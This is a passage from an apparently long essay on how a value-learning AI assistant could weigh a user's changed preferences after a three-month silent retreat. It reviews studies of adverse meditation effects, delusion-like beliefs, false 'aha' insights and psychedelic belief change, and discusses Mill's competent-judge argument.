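| People who answered the questions on adverse experiences | 315 | 396 |
| Reported an adverse experience on the general question | 27.9% | 10.1% |
| Ticked at least one problem on a checklist | 65.4% | 41.9% |
| Reported some impairment | 6.7% | 3% |
| Were glad to have taken part, among those with an adverse experience | 89.8% | 90% |
| Average time spent meditating | 3.76 hours | 1.27 hours |

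The adults' rate was lower partly because the researchers changed the question. They asked the students about "challenging, difficult, or distressing" experiences that resulted from meditation, but asked the adults only about distressing ones that seemed to come from using the app. The adults were also less anxious to begin with and meditated for about a third as long. Impairment lasted a day or less for 14 of the 21 students who reported it. A tenth of the students and a quarter of the adults never answered these questions. If all of them had had adverse experiences, the rates would be 35.3% for the students and 32.8% for the adults.

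The researchers claim that meditation did not cause these experiences, because adults who skipped the meditations reported adverse experiences about as often as those who did them. In both trials, the researchers randomly assigned people to versions of the program, such as one long session a day or two short ones, but they assigned nobody to skip meditation. The 47 adults in the comparison group selected themselves. Of these, 16 took only the lessons, and 31 did only an introductory meditation of about five minutes. Some of those 31 may have stopped because the meditation upset them, and their adverse experiences would then be counted among those of people who didn't meditate.

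The comparison group is also very small. At the overall rate of 10.1%, about five of the 47 would report an adverse experience, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to about 23%. The lack of a significant difference therefore does not rule out a sizeable effect of meditation. The data better support the researchers' weaker claim that at least some of the distress had other sources. In the students' trial, depression, anxiety and loneliness beforehand predicted more frequent adverse experiences, but time spent meditating did not. The researchers acknowledge that they had no proper control group and so could not test for causation.

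Beloborodova and colleagues summarise better evidence from three earlier randomised trials of digital meditation programs. In all three, people assigned to meditate were less likely than people on a waiting list to become more depressed or anxious. But a program can still harm a few people while reducing the total number who get worse.

It is encouraging that nine in ten were glad, but people can be glad of an experience that harmed them. The adults were also rating the whole app, including its lessons, and anyone who disliked it enough to leave the study gave no rating.

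*Adverse Experiences in Brief Meditation Practices* (Simonsson, Jiwani and colleagues, 2026) did have a proper control group. The researchers randomly assigned 5,049 American and British adults to spend five or ten minutes either on a guided practice (mindfulness, self-compassion or gratitude) or using the internet as usual. Overall, 4.1% had a distressing experience, and the meditators were no more likely to have one than the internet users (odds ratio 1.05, 95% confidence interval 0.76 to 1.47). The meditators were also less likely to end up in a worse mood. A single short practice therefore seems about as safe as ordinary browsing, though some of the internet users may have been reading upsetting news, which would make meditation look safer by comparison.

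People in the ten-minute groups had about 1.4 times the odds of distress of those in the five-minute groups. This doesn't show that more meditation does more harm, because the ten-minute groups included internet users as well as meditators, and the researchers found no significant difference in how the extra time affected the two.

Lena's assistant can learn little from these results about a long retreat. Her roughly 900 hours of practice are about 240 times what the students did and 700 times what the adults did. Beloborodova and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about doses even 10 or 50 times greater than those they studied. The setting also differs, since an app user can stop at any moment and phone a friend, while people on retreat may sleep less, sit still for hours and hardly speak. Both trials excluded anyone who had ever attended a retreat, and the trial with adults also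 excluded anyone with a history of psychosis or mania.

The app researchers cite one encouraging retreat study, by Hadash and colleagues, with a matched comparison group. Participants rated their most intense adverse experiences as more beneficial than harmful. But there is still no good estimate of how often three months of silent practice makes someone ill.

### Beliefs that resemble delusions

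For a value learner, the most troublesome harm is a change in what a person believes, because her requests will change with it. In *I was trying to save the world*, Solomonova, Lindahl and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes in interviews with 68 Western Buddhists. These were the 60 people from *The varieties of contemplative experience* and eight more who practised vipassana as taught by S.N. Goenka, whose organisation runs ten-day silent retreats.

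Thirty-three of the 68 meditators described delusion-like ideation, meaning unusual beliefs that resemble delusions, whether or not the person is ill. One example is the belief that one has a mission to save the world. All 68 had experienced difficulties with meditation, so the share among meditators in general is probably much lower. The researchers sorted the beliefs into eight types, and about half of the 33 people had more than one type.

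| Type | People | Example from the interviews |
|---|---|---|
| Special knowledge | 13 | Feeling what was happening to people in other places |
| Death or dying | 9 | An unshakeable feeling of being dead |
| Danger from others | 8 | People were trying to steal the meditator's brain |
| Grandiosity | 7 | A duty to sacrifice oneself for mankind |
| General paranoia | 7 | Every sound meant that something bad was about to happen |
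| Being controlled | 5 | An energy with a will of its own moved the body |
| Ideas of reference | 5 | A number was a personal message about enlightenment |
| Misidentification | 2 | A teacher was secretly part of an evil plot |

The researchers deliberately made the category broad. It includes beliefs that the meditators themselves later called delusional, beliefs that alarmed a teacher or relative, and some that would be ordinary in a traditional Buddhist setting but strange in a Western clinic, such as an insight into a past life. Such beliefs are not rare outside meditation either. The researchers cite estimates that 10% to 30% of people without a psychiatric illness have some delusional ideas.

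In 27 of the 33 cases (82%), the beliefs persisted when the person wasn't meditating, though some may have lasted just a few days. Twenty-two people had distress or disruption to their lives. Nine received antipsychotic drugs and four went into hospital. Sixteen said they kept meditating and three said they stopped. All these counts are minimums, because the interviews were open-ended.

People with these beliefs were about as likely to have a psychiatric history (10 of 33) as the other interviewees (10 of 35). A psychiatric history may still increase the risk, because the researchers had excluded anyone whose existing condition could explain the whole episode. But an assistant couldn't rule out such beliefs in Lena just because she had no psychiatric history.

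The 33 people disagreed about what had happened to them. Seven thought it was psychiatric. Fifteen had received psychiatric care or a diagnosis but still thought the experience was partly or entirely religious. The other eleven had never considered a psychiatric explanation or had rejected one. Severity didn't determine how people interpreted their experience, since some gave a religious meaning to long and distressing episodes while others described brief ones as paranoia or delusion.

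Two of the interviews are directly relevant to Lena's requests. One meditator became certain on retreat about what to do at work and thought this was a wonderful insight, but the plan seemed absurd as soon as the retreat ended. A woman with no psychiatric history became frightened and paranoid during her first retreat, and three days after it ended she was in hospital. Three weeks later she began meditating again because she felt a "special need inside to restart that experience", and the paranoia returned within about three days. Lena's wish to meditate full time could come from insight, but a strong wish to keep meditating can also be part of an illness.

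### The man who had to save mankind

A 23-year-old American with no history of trauma or mental illness went on his fourth ten-day Goenka retreat. The first three had gone well, and this time he tried much harder. Around the eighth day he began to have visions in which he needed to sacrifice himself to save mankind. At first he thought this was "kind of crazy", but then he could no longer recognise the visions as mental images. When Goenka mentioned a tree in a recorded talk, the man took it as a personal instruction to sit under one and suffer as the Buddha had.

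He came to believe that the retreat was a set-up and that people became free by leaving. One evening he marched into the meditation hall, pointed at a teacher and declared "I am!", thinking this was the code word that would show he had understood. A teacher suggested he go to hospital. An assistant drove him there but let him decide whether to go in. He refused because he thought the trip was part of the set-up.

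He then rejoined the retreat, and the staff let him drive home other participants, who found his behaviour so unnerving that they asked to get out of the car. Back home, his terrified parents found him sitting cross-legged under a tree. He saw therapists for a few months but never received a diagnosis or took medication, and his belief that events contained messages for him faded over six months. He still thought some of the experience had been spiritual.

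The assistant at the hospital door may have meant to respect the man's choice, but the man based that choice on the same belief that made him need help. An AI assistant would probably have avoided harming him by waiting six months before acting on any such wish.

### The man on the balcony

Another American, aged 51 when the researchers interviewed him, never lost his belief, so waiting for it to fade would not have worked. He had practised vipassana on and off from the age of 25, and more seriously from 35, after a personal crisis. About six months later he began to feel an "energy" that pushed his body into yoga poses, including some he didn't know. Over many years he came to see it as a spiritual guide, and sometimes as a "trickster". He eventually gave up vipassana as his main practice and focused on learning when to surrender to the energy and when not to.

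Once, in the bath after a game of basketball, he felt the energy lift him out of the water and walk him to a sliding glass door on the second floor. He was fully aware but chose to let it move him. He opened the door and saw his leg rising, as if to climb onto the edge of the balcony. He suddenly understood that the energy wanted to fly and didn't know he couldn't. He pulled back, trembling, and concluded that he could not always trust it.

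He never sought psychiatric help. He became a spiritual teacher, and he believes that the energy works through him to heal and teach others. He says the experience has brought him peace and anchored him in loving-kindness. The evidence for this good outcome is his own word, and the researchers don't report what his students or family think.

On the balcony he could still doubt the energy while it was moving him, whereas the younger man could no longer doubt his visions. An assistant that looked at his life at 51 might reasonably conclude that his new values were stable and good for him. But because of those same values, he had let the energy take him to the edge of the balcony. A person can later endorse a change even if, at some moments during it, doing what he wanted would have killed him.

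### How teachers and clinicians tell progress from illness

Meditation teachers have to make such judgments during an episode. *Progress or Pathology?* (Lindahl, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) identifies eleven criteria that 60 of these meditators and 32 teachers and clinicians used to make them. Teachers consider what the experience is like, how distressing it is, how long it lasts, and whether the person can control it, question it and still function. They also consider how it began, whether the person has been ill before, whether it does them good or harm over time, and whether it fits their culture or tradition. Finally, teachers consider whether they have the skill and time to help.

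Suicidal thoughts, mania and delusions were among the things that alarmed nearly everyone. Teachers disagreed about visions. A Zen teacher told a student that her hallucination was encouraging but that she should let it go, whereas a Theravada teacher considered any vision a serious warning sign. Context mattered too. A teacher in Solomonova and colleagues' study said that a remark about the self could be normal on retreat but sound worrying in a grocery store.

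Distress is an unreliable sign of harm because some Buddhist maps of progress include a stage of terror. One teacher distinguished a student who feels terror but stays in her seat from one who has to run out of the room. Another, who taught in a monastery, thought each difficult stage should last no more than a day, while a third thought the stages together could last for months or years. Some teachers treated loss of ordinary functioning as close to the definition of mental illness. Others expected a period of it after intensive practice, though the consequences can be serious. One meditator hit seven parked cars because his perception of distance was distorted.

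Lindahl and colleagues have the most doubts about two of the criteria. One is whether an experience benefits the person in the long run, which nobody can know at the time. A teacher who expects suffering to turn into growth may recommend more meditation to someone who is getting worse. The other is psychiatric history. Some teachers assumed that only people with an existing condition get into serious trouble, so they took the trouble as a sign of one. Used together, the two criteria let a teacher credit meditation for good outcomes and blame the student's past for bad ones. Teachers and retreat centres also aren't neutral judges, because they have reputations to protect.

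Many teachers asked whether the person needed help now, and left open whether her experience was religious or a sign of illness. Someone can need sleep, medication or a break from meditation even if her experience was a real religious insight. Lindahl and colleagues would also like the meditator's own values to guide the assessment, but they recognise that someone who is manic may be unable to tell what serves those values. They found little consensus among teachers, and nobody has yet followed meditators over time to see which criteria predict how they fare.

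Lena's assistant could still use the more practical criteria. It could ask whether she is sleeping, whether she can manage ordinary tasks and whether she can imagine being wrong about the project. If her answers were bad, the assistant would have reason to hold off on giving away her savings and to encourage her to see a doctor. Good answers would make an acute illness less likely, but they wouldn't show that her new values were wiser than her old ones. Several teachers said they couldn't judge from a single report and needed to know a student well over a long time. An assistant with records of how Lena usually sleeps, writes and spends would have some of the background they wanted.

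## How far can reports from these states be trusted?

Suppose Lena's answers show that she sleeps well, copes with ordinary tasks and can imagine being wrong. She also tells the assistant that she felt a deep peace on retreat, that she no longer loses her temper with colleagues, that she has seen there is no self, and that success isn't worth wanting. She is equally sure of all four claims, but the assistant shouldn't be, because she is in a much better position to know some of them than others.

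### How it felt

Lena is the best witness to her own peace, though she could be lying, misremembering, or using "peace" in a sense she learned from her teachers. If the assistant sees no sign of any of these, it has no better evidence than her word.

Jeffery Martin collected an unusually large set of such reports for *Clusters of Individuals Experiences form a Continuum of Persistent Non-Symbolic Experience* (2020). Martin interviewed 319 adults, mostly for 6 to 12 hours each. All of them said they had lived for at least a year with "persistent non-symbolic experience", Martin's neutral term for what religious traditions call enlightenment or union with God. The experience had lasted ten years on average, and about 14% of the participants had never meditated.

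All the interviewees described a deep sense that life was fundamentally all right. Nearly all had noticed a change in their thoughts, and most estimated that thoughts about themselves had dropped by 80% to 95%. Martin sorted about 95% of the interviewees into four groups, called "locations". At Location 1, the mind grew quieter and the self seemed to extend beyond the body. At Location 2, people no longer felt that there was someone inside doing the seeing and hearing. At Location 3, they felt merged with God or with a consciousness that pervaded everything, and had one constant emotion, a blend of love, joy and compassion. At Location 4, they reported no emotion, no individual self and no sense of making decisions.

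These interviews have several weaknesses. Martin recruited people whose communities supported their claims, found many of them through one another, and had no comparison group. The blog Slate Star Codex (2019) points out that Martin practises Reiki, a form of spiritual healing, and isn't especially sceptical, but still finds the project interesting. In the interviews' favour, Martin published none of the answers until he had collected most of them, and people of different religions, and people with no religion, described similar feelings.

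A minority of people noticed the change only hours, months or years after it happened, including some who had been looking for it. Many also said they had previously felt a constant sense that something wasn't quite right. For some, it had been so faint that they noticed it only once it had gone. They may have discovered a real discontent, as people notice a fan when it stops, or they may remember an ordinary past as worse than it was because the present feels so good.

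Interviews held years later can't separate these possibilities. Lena's assistant can do better because it has notes from the time on what she said about her working days. If those notes don't support her account of the past, it should trust what she says she feels now much more than what she says she used to feel.

### Calm that other people didn't see

Lena's claim about her temper is different because her colleagues can check it. Martin's interviewees said they behaved much as before, with the same hobbies, mannerisms and politics, and some who had worried about explaining themselves at work were puzzled when nobody noticed a difference. But many of the meditators in *The varieties of contemplative experience* had changed their goals. Losing the ordinary sense of self evidently doesn't necessarily make someone want to leave her job, so Lena's wish to leave hers may have another cause.

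People can also feel transformed while still behaving as they did before. Many men in Martin's sample said being cut off in traffic used to upset them. Those at Locations 1 and 2 might still swear and make a rude gesture, but said they were calm again within 2 to 90 seconds. Similarly, Lena could honestly report that anger no longer has a hold on her while her colleagues still hear her snap at them.

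Martin found that people near Location 4 misjudged their memory in both directions. They often thought they could no longer recall their own lives, yet they answered questions about their past as fully as anyone else. But they really did forget appointments, and their homes had lists stuck to doors, televisions and computer screens.

The clearest mismatch concerned stress. Martin's first participant was a retired doctor in his sixties at Location 2. His father and sister had died within about a week, and he was also dealing with a serious problem involving one of his children. He told Martin that he felt deeply peaceful and positive. Meanwhile, a second researcher privately asked the man's girlfriend about signs of stress. She said that he was sleeping badly, that he had a poor appetite, tense muscles and a reduced sex drive, and that his health was suffering. He had noticed none of this,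 although he had been trained to spot such signs in patients.

Martin made follow-up visits to two other participants under severe stress and found the same mismatch. Three cases can't show how common it is, and nobody measured stress hormones or sleep. Grieving people who have never meditated also say they are fine when they aren't. But the doctor may have felt as peaceful as he said while under stress he didn't notice. If so, an assistant that treated "I feel calm" as proof that he was coping would have missed a reason to lighten his week.

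Being calm also didn't reliably predict staying calm. Martin came across 17 people who had lost the state after having it for one to 23 years, nine of them during a period of extreme stress. One woman's father had died, her son was unlikely to survive an illness and her husband had left her. She said she felt her usual equanimity until the state disappeared. Most people who still had the state believed nobody could lose it.

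Lena's own report is therefore a starting point for judging her conduct. If a decision depends on whether she is coping, her sleep, her spending and what the people around her observe are better evidence than how calm she feels.

### Denying the self and fearing its end

When Lena says there is no self, she may be describing an experience, such as the missing observer of Location 2, or she may be stating a doctrine. Buddhist philosophers hold that a person is a changing collection of traits and mental events, and that people fear death because they imagine a lasting self that will be destroyed. If they are right, someone who stopped believing in that self should fear death less and care more about others.

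In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues tested this prediction. They asked 520 people how similar they expected to be to their present selves in a week, a year and five years, on a scale from 0 to 100, and whether they had a core self that never changes. A largely overlapping group said which thoughts helped them cope with death. A larger group of 1,585 people rated their fear of dying, including their fear of "the loss and destruction of the self".

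Finally, 1,181 people imagined that they had six months to live and owned a single dose of medicine that would give them six more months. They could give it to a stranger instead, whose life it would extend by anything from a month or less to more than five years. The last column of the table shows how many would keep the medicine however much the stranger would gain.

| Group | Similarity to future self (0–100) | Belief in a core self (1–7) | Takes comfort in there being no lasting self | Fear of losing the self (1–7) | Always keeps the medicine |
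|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibetan monastics | 6.1 | 1.71 | 95% | 5.74 | 72.1% |
| Lay Tibetans | 49.0 | 3.11 | 45% | 3.04 | Not asked |
| Bhutanese Buddhists | 52.1 | 2.99 | 75% | 3.63 | Not asked |
| Hindus in India | 56.8 | 5.38 | 67% | 3.27 | 34.3% |
| Christian Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 0% | 3.11 | 25.7% |
| Nonreligious Americans | 78.7 (all Americans) | 5.45 (all Americans) | 9% | 3.33 | 31.2% |

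The monastics denied the self most firmly, feared its destruction most and were the least willing to give up the medicine. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Buddhist teaching also suggests less fear, since 30 Tibetan scholars who answered as a good Buddhist should gave an average fear of 2.23. The monastics feared death as a whole no more than most other groups did, so the difference was specifically in their fear of losing the self.

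The monastics may have been reciting what they had learned. All of them rated their similarity to themselves in five years as zero, even though the question was about ordinary things such as personality, likes and ambitions. Nichols and colleagues don't think they were insincere. They suggest that remembering past experiences and imagining future ones keeps producing a sense of being the same person, whatever someone believes. Buddhist philosophers similarly say that argument can remove a belief in the self, but only long meditation can remove the instinct behind it.

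None of the participants were long-term meditators, so the results can't show whether someone like Lena would be less afraid. The medicine was also imaginary, and some monastics may have kept it because they thought their lives would do more good than a stranger's. But people can evidently deny the self on every question and still strongly want to protect it. So if Lena says there is no lasting self, her assistant shouldn't conclude that she doesn't care whether her future self is poor.

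### The feeling of insight

Lena says she saw that there is no self. It felt like knowledge, and she doesn't think she is reciting a doctrine. The philosopher and psychologist William James called this the "noetic quality" of mystical states. *Endorsement of metaphysical idealism mediates a link between past use of psychedelics* summarises the philosopher Walter Stace's view that such states seem to reveal a single reality behind the one people perceive, which is sacred and in some sense conscious.

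The everyday version of this feeling is the "aha" moment, which is often a good guide. *The Aha! Glow* reports that, across anagrams, picture puzzles and magic tricks, solutions that come with an aha are more likely to be right than those people reach step by step. *What about False Insights?* found that wrong solutions can bring an aha too, though usually a weaker and less certain one. In *Eliciting false insights with semantic priming*, researchers reliably produced false ahas by getting people to think about a topic and then showing them anagrams that looked like words related to it.

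In *Irrelevant insights make worldviews ring true* (2022), Laukkonen, Kaveladze and colleagues tested whether an aha moment can make an unrelated claim seem truer. Participants saw an unfinished sentence, such as "Free will is a powerful ____", with the scrambled letters "oinliusl" below it. They had 15 seconds to find the missing word, "illusion". They then rated the truth of the whole sentence from 1 to 12 and said whether they had felt an aha moment. Solving the anagram completes the sentence but provides no evidence that free will is an illusion.

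The researchers ran the experiment twice, each time with 1,500 Americans. Ratings averaged 7.21 with an aha and 6.35 without one in the first run, and 7.34 and 6.52 in the second. The difference remained among anagrams that people had solved, so getting the answer right doesn't explain it. *The dark side of Eureka* (2020) reports an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers with 300 people. According to the abstract in Lewis's *I Knew It* (2020), solved anagrams made statements seem truer even when the statements were false.

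In a further experiment, people solved the anagram ten seconds before they saw the claim, and an aha made no significant difference to their ratings (6.20 with one and 6.02 without). The aha therefore has to coincide with the claim. Nobody went back later to ask people about claims that an aha had already made more convincing, so this result doesn't show that the aha's influence wears off in ten seconds.

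The effect is small, less than one point on a 12-point scale, and the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to have an aha moment. So people who felt more engaged by a sentence might have been more likely both to believe it and to report an aha. It is also unknown whether the effect grows with the intensity of the feeling. A retreat can produce much stronger feelings than an anagram, but it also gives people months to think.

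The same data show why an aha is informative about anagrams. In the first run, people felt an aha on about 62% of the anagrams they solved and 21% of those they didn't. An aha was therefore about three times as likely when they had solved the anagram, so a learner using Bayes' rule would triple its odds that they had. That ratio can't be worked out for a claim about ultimate reality, because there is no answer key. If Lena would have felt just as certain whether or not the claim was true, the ratio is 1 and her certainty should not change the assistant's estimate.

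Laukkonen and colleagues mention John Nash, who won a Nobel prize for work in mathematics and believed that aliens were recruiting him to save the world. Nash said he took his ideas about supernatural beings seriously because they came to him the same way his mathematical ideas did. He could test the mathematics by writing a proof. Meditators can also have delusion-like ideas that come with the same sense of revelation.

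Martin's interviews give another reason for doubt. People at Location 3 were certain of an all-pervasive consciousness, or of God. Those who moved on to Location 4 no longer sensed either, and felt even more certain that their new experience was true. One Theravada teacher was so sure a man at Location 4 was merely stuck in a jhana that he entered the jhana himself so Martin could compare the two. The teacher later reconsidered, and eventually experienced Location 4 himself. Since people felt certain of each new view in turn, their certainty can't be a reliable sign that any of these views is true.

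### What people believe after psychedelics

Psychedelic drugs are a useful comparison because researchers can ask people what they believe shortly before and after an intense experience. In *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs*, Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues (2021) surveyed people planning to attend a psychedelic ceremony. The 122 people in the main comparison moved away from physicalism, the view that everything is ultimately physical. The change was modest after four weeks (0.33 standard deviations) and slightly larger after six months (0.46).

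People who had felt emotionally in tune with others at the ceremony changed their beliefs more, and this link depended on how much they tended to conform to their peers. The finding is a correlation, and a belief that spreads through a group may still be true. But if Lena's beliefs came partly from three months among people who shared them, their agreement with her is weaker evidence than if they had reached the same view independently.

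A larger study found hardly any such change. Nayak, White and colleagues (2024), in *Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, followed people who were planning to take psilocybin, the active drug in magic mushrooms. Their advertisements didn't mention beliefs. On a scale from −3 to 3, average agreement with materialism among 623 people was −1.07 beforehand and −1.05 two to three months later. Belief that mind and body are separate also barely changed. However, people became more inclined to attribute minds to other things. Among the 255 who answered these questions every time, agreement that insects can be conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38, with smaller rises for plants and rocks.

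Surveys that rely on memory suggest much larger changes in belief than surveys that question people before and after a psychedelic experience. In one memory-based survey that Nayak and colleagues describe, which was advertised as being about belief change, 36% of people said they had been non-believers before the experience and only 13% said they still were. *Navigating groundlessness* cites another in which half of the atheists who had taken the drug DMT said they had stopped being atheists. When Nayak and colleagues asked 657 people before and after, the proportions of believers and non-believers changed little or not at all.

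The follow-up may understate how much people changed, because some of the nearly 8,000 who answered the first survey dropped out, and they may have changed more than those who stayed. Still, people asked to look back on a powerful experience may well overstate how much it changed their minds. Lena may do the same when she describes what she believed before the retreat.

### James, Russell and the ordinary mind

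In *The Varieties of Religious Experience* (1902), James argued that mystical states are rightly authoritative for the people who have them. To those people they are as direct as sight, and everyone else's beliefs also rest on experience. But he thought outsiders had no duty to accept what mystics reported, partly because mystics disagree, and partly because people with delusions have similar feelings of revelation. He also argued that the existence of these states shows that ordinary consciousness is only one kind among several, and so shouldn't be treated as the only authority on what is true.

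Bertrand Russell replied to arguments of this kind in *Religion and Science* (1935). He compared a man who eats little and sees heaven with one who drinks much and sees snakes. Both have abnormal perceptions because they have put their bodies into abnormal conditions. Ordinary perception has to match the facts to some extent because people need it to survive, but Russell saw no reason to expect the same of perceptions in abnormal states. On this view, agreement among mystics is weak evidence that they are right, since drinkers also agree about seeing snakes. If similar practices put mystics' brains into similar conditions, they could all make the same mistake.

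A defender of meditation can reply to Russell that people need to see cliffs and tigers accurately to survive, but they don't need to judge accurately what is worth wanting. An animal that always wants another meal or higher status may leave more offspring than a contented one, even if getting them never satisfies it for long. Robert Wright argues along these lines in *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017). If he is right, craving constantly distorts ordinary judgment by making success seem more satisfying and insults more important than they are.

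People in that condition might not notice it, just as some of Martin's interviewees said they hadn't noticed their discontent until it went away. The participants who found claims truer after an aha moment were also in an ordinary state of mind. So if a sober observer doubts Lena because her state of mind is unusual, Lena can fairly ask why the usual state should be the standard.

This reply works against anyone who dismisses her simply for being unusual, but it doesn't show that she is right, since two witnesses can both be unreliable. Losing craving could also remove useful information. *Intuitive self models 6 awakening enlightenment PNSE*, a forum post about Martin's findings, asks what anxiety is good for and whether losing it is an improvement. The retired doctor might have looked after himself better that week if he had felt the strain his girlfriend saw.

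The reply is also much weaker for claims about the physical world, which can be checked by methods that don't depend on anyone's state of mind. If a meditator says that rocks are conscious, she can't defend the claim by pointing out that her critics want promotions. For claims about the world, Russell is right that revelation alone is poor evidence, and James gave it too much authority even for the mystic herself. Once Lena learns how easily people can have a feeling of insight about an unsupported claim, she has a reason to doubt her own. She can reasonably stand by her report of what the experience was like, which is some evidence that a mind can work without feeling like a self. But she needs further arguments to conclude that nobody has a self.

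### What is worth wanting

The doubt about ordinary consciousness matters most for values, because no laboratory test can check them. The earlier Lena, who worked late because she was afraid of failing, had no better way to prove that success was worth it. Russell was more sympathetic to mysticism on questions of value. In *Mysticism and Logic* (1914), he commended it as an attitude towards life but rejected it as a creed about the world.

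Some intense experiences seem to change what people say they value. In *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values* (2026), Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues gave 89 healthy volunteers 10 mg of psilocybin, 25 mg or a placebo. In *Can a psychedelic journey change what you value most?* (2026), Petrova reports that people in both psilocybin groups said they appreciated life more, accepted themselves more and cared more about others. These changes were still present after 85 days. The 10 mg group also cared less about worldly achievement. People who had felt the most euphoria and oneness with the universe reported the greatest changes.

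But the volunteers rated from memory how much they had changed, and most could probably tell whether they had received the drug. *Characterization and prediction of acute and sustained response to psychedelic psilocybin*, a study of psilocybin on a mindfulness retreat, also found a link between losing the boundaries of the self and self-reported changes four months later, using a similar questionnaire.

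Calder, Diehl and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in neuroticism and values after naturalistic use of psychedelics and MDMA*, instead asked people to rate the importance of twelve values before and after taking a drug. A week later, 74 people rated family, intimate relationships, community life and spirituality as more important, by about half a point to one point out of ten. After four weeks, only family was still rated higher. The drugs, settings and questions differed from those in the placebo trial, and only 58 people completed every survey, so the comparison isn't exact. Still, the results suggest that a value can feel permanently changed and be mostly back to normal within a month.

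Satisfaction with a new outlook is also weaker evidence than it seems that the outlook is better. Almost all of Martin's interviewees said they wouldn't go back, even to recover their memory for appointments. This is good evidence that the state was pleasant, since they would have been less likely to say so if it had felt bad. But people tended to prefer whichever location they were in, even if they had argued for a different one earlier. Some who had moved forward and then back could explain why they would once have ranked the later location higher. If people would prefer their present state whether or not it was better, their preference can't show that it is.

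Lena's sense of clarity has a similar problem. People at Location 2 often felt that every situation had one correct choice, and many followed that feeling even when the choice made no logical sense. A person in this condition would be sincere about what she wanted and hard to dissuade, but her confidence would be weak evidence of how the choice would turn out.

Lena's assistant can therefore accept that she no longer wants success, as long as her choices bear this out, but give much less weight to her claim that success isn't worth wanting. It can give that claim more weight if she has reasons that don't depend on how clear the claim feels. She might say, for example, that every success on the project pleased her for a day and then left her anxious about the next one. The assistant can check this against its six years of notes. If the notes show that pattern, Lena supplied the evidence herself,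 in an ordinary state of mind before the retreat, and the retreat helped her notice it. If they show that she was happy for weeks whenever a new clinic started using the software, the assistant should tell her that before she gives the project up.

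## Is someone who has lived in both states the better judge?

If the assistant shows Lena those notes, she has a reply. She lived through the six years they describe, and she has now lived another way as well. The assistant has lived neither life, and the woman who set up the project had known only one. Lena can therefore say that nobody else is in a position to compare them. In steps, her argument is:

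1. Only someone who has lived both lives can compare them properly.
2. The later Lena has lived both lives, and the earlier Lena had lived only one.
3. The preference of the person who can compare the lives properly should decide which is better for her.
4. Therefore the assistant should go by what Lena prefers now.

Nothing in this depends on how certain she felt on retreat, so the evidence about false insights doesn't refute it.

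### Mill's competent judges

The best-known version of the argument is in John Stuart Mill's *Utilitarianism* (1863). Mill held that happiness is pleasure and the absence of pain. Critics called this a doctrine fit for pigs, and Mill answered that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. To find out which of two pleasures is better, he said, we must ask people who know both. If all or almost all of them clearly prefer one, leaving aside any moral duty to prefer it, that one is more desirable. If they disagree, the majority decides. Mill thought there was no other way to settle the question, since only people who have felt two pains can judge even which is sharper.

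This is why Mill said it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. The fool may disagree, but he knows only his own side of the question. Lena would say that she is now like Socrates and that her former self was like the fool. A disappointed colleague might say the opposite, because Mill also warned against confusing happiness with contentment. Someone who wants little is easy to satisfy, and the retreat may have made Lena content mainly by leaving her with fewer wants.

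Mill's test also requires more than Lena's argument does. The judges must be "equally capable of appreciating and enjoying" both pleasures, as well as acquainted with them. Mill needed this condition because some people are full of noble enthusiasm when young and become lazy and selfish later. They have known both ways of living and seem to have chosen the worse one. Mill replied that they had already lost the capacity for the better one. He compared this capacity to a tender plant that dies if a person's work and company don't nourish it.

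That reply is a little too convenient, because without a separate test of what people can still enjoy, Mill can disqualify anyone who disagrees with him. But the condition is sensible. A woman who drank wine for twenty years and then lost her sense of smell is a poor judge of whether wine is better than water. Some of the meditators in *The varieties of contemplative experience* had lost the desire for things they used to enjoy. If that has happened to Lena, her long experience of the project doesn't qualify her to say it isn't worth having. If she would still be delighted to hear that a new clinic had started using the software, but would rather meditate, she meets the condition.

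Even then, her verdict would cover less than she wants. Mill gave people who have lived both ways authority over which way of life is more agreeable, apart from its moral attributes and consequences, but they have no special authority over whether rural clinics need the software.

### What Lena has and hasn't lived

The second premise is weaker than it looks. Lena knows what it was like to run the project with her old mind and to be on retreat as her mind changed. She is now choosing between running the project and meditating full time, and she hasn't lived either of those lives with her new mind. Perhaps fear of failure made the work miserable, and she would now find it easy. Three months of retreat, with savings in the bank and a job to return to, is also different from living in a monastery without them. She is well placed to say that the retreat was better than the years before it, but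 the decision she has asked the assistant to carry out is about how to live from now on. A few ordinary weeks at work would give her some of the experience she lacks.

Her comparison also depends on how she remembers the old life. Schwarz and Strack (1999), in *Reports of Subjective Well-Being*, reviewed research on how people answer when asked how happy they are with their lives as a whole. People form a judgment on the spot from whatever comes to mind, so the context can change the answer considerably. Kahneman and Riis distinguish experienced well-being, how life feels from moment to moment, from evaluated well-being, what people think of their lives when they consider them. The two don't always match. In her first week home, Lena has a vivid memory of the retreat and probably only a handful of scenes from six years of work.

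The philosopher Krister Bykvist would give her comparison even less authority. In *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, he argues that how good a life is for someone depends on how she feels about it while leading it, not on whether she prefers it to another life. On this view, what Lena said about the project on ordinary working days is better evidence of how good that life was than what she says about it now. The view also limits the earlier Lena's authority, because any dislike she had of the idea of a monastery shows nothing about how good living there would be for her.

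A worse problem is that the experience may have changed the judge as well as informed her. A man who was happy for forty years and is now severely depressed has also lived in both states. Suppose he says he now sees that his happiness was an illusion and life was never worth living. By Lena's argument, he is a better judge of this than he was before he became ill. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the obvious explanation is that the illness has changed what he can feel and remember. Lena can answer that she isn't ill. She may be right, but she needs evidence of it besides having lived in both states, because the depressed man has done that too.

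### The people who went back

Mill would have polled everyone who was qualified, and Lena is only one of those people. People who meditate intensively for years and then return to ordinary life have known life before, during and after practice, so by Lena's first premise they are better judges than she is. Their verdicts are also the hardest to collect. Martin, for example, mostly interviewed people still in their enlightened state.

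The result depends heavily on who gets counted. Suppose 100 people take up full-time practice, and ten years later 60 are still practising and prefer it to their old lives. Of the 40 who left, 30 wish they had never started. Someone who visited the monasteries would find all 60 in favour, while a full count would find 70 in favour and 30 against, a majority but far from "all or almost all". These numbers are invented, and nobody has done the full count.

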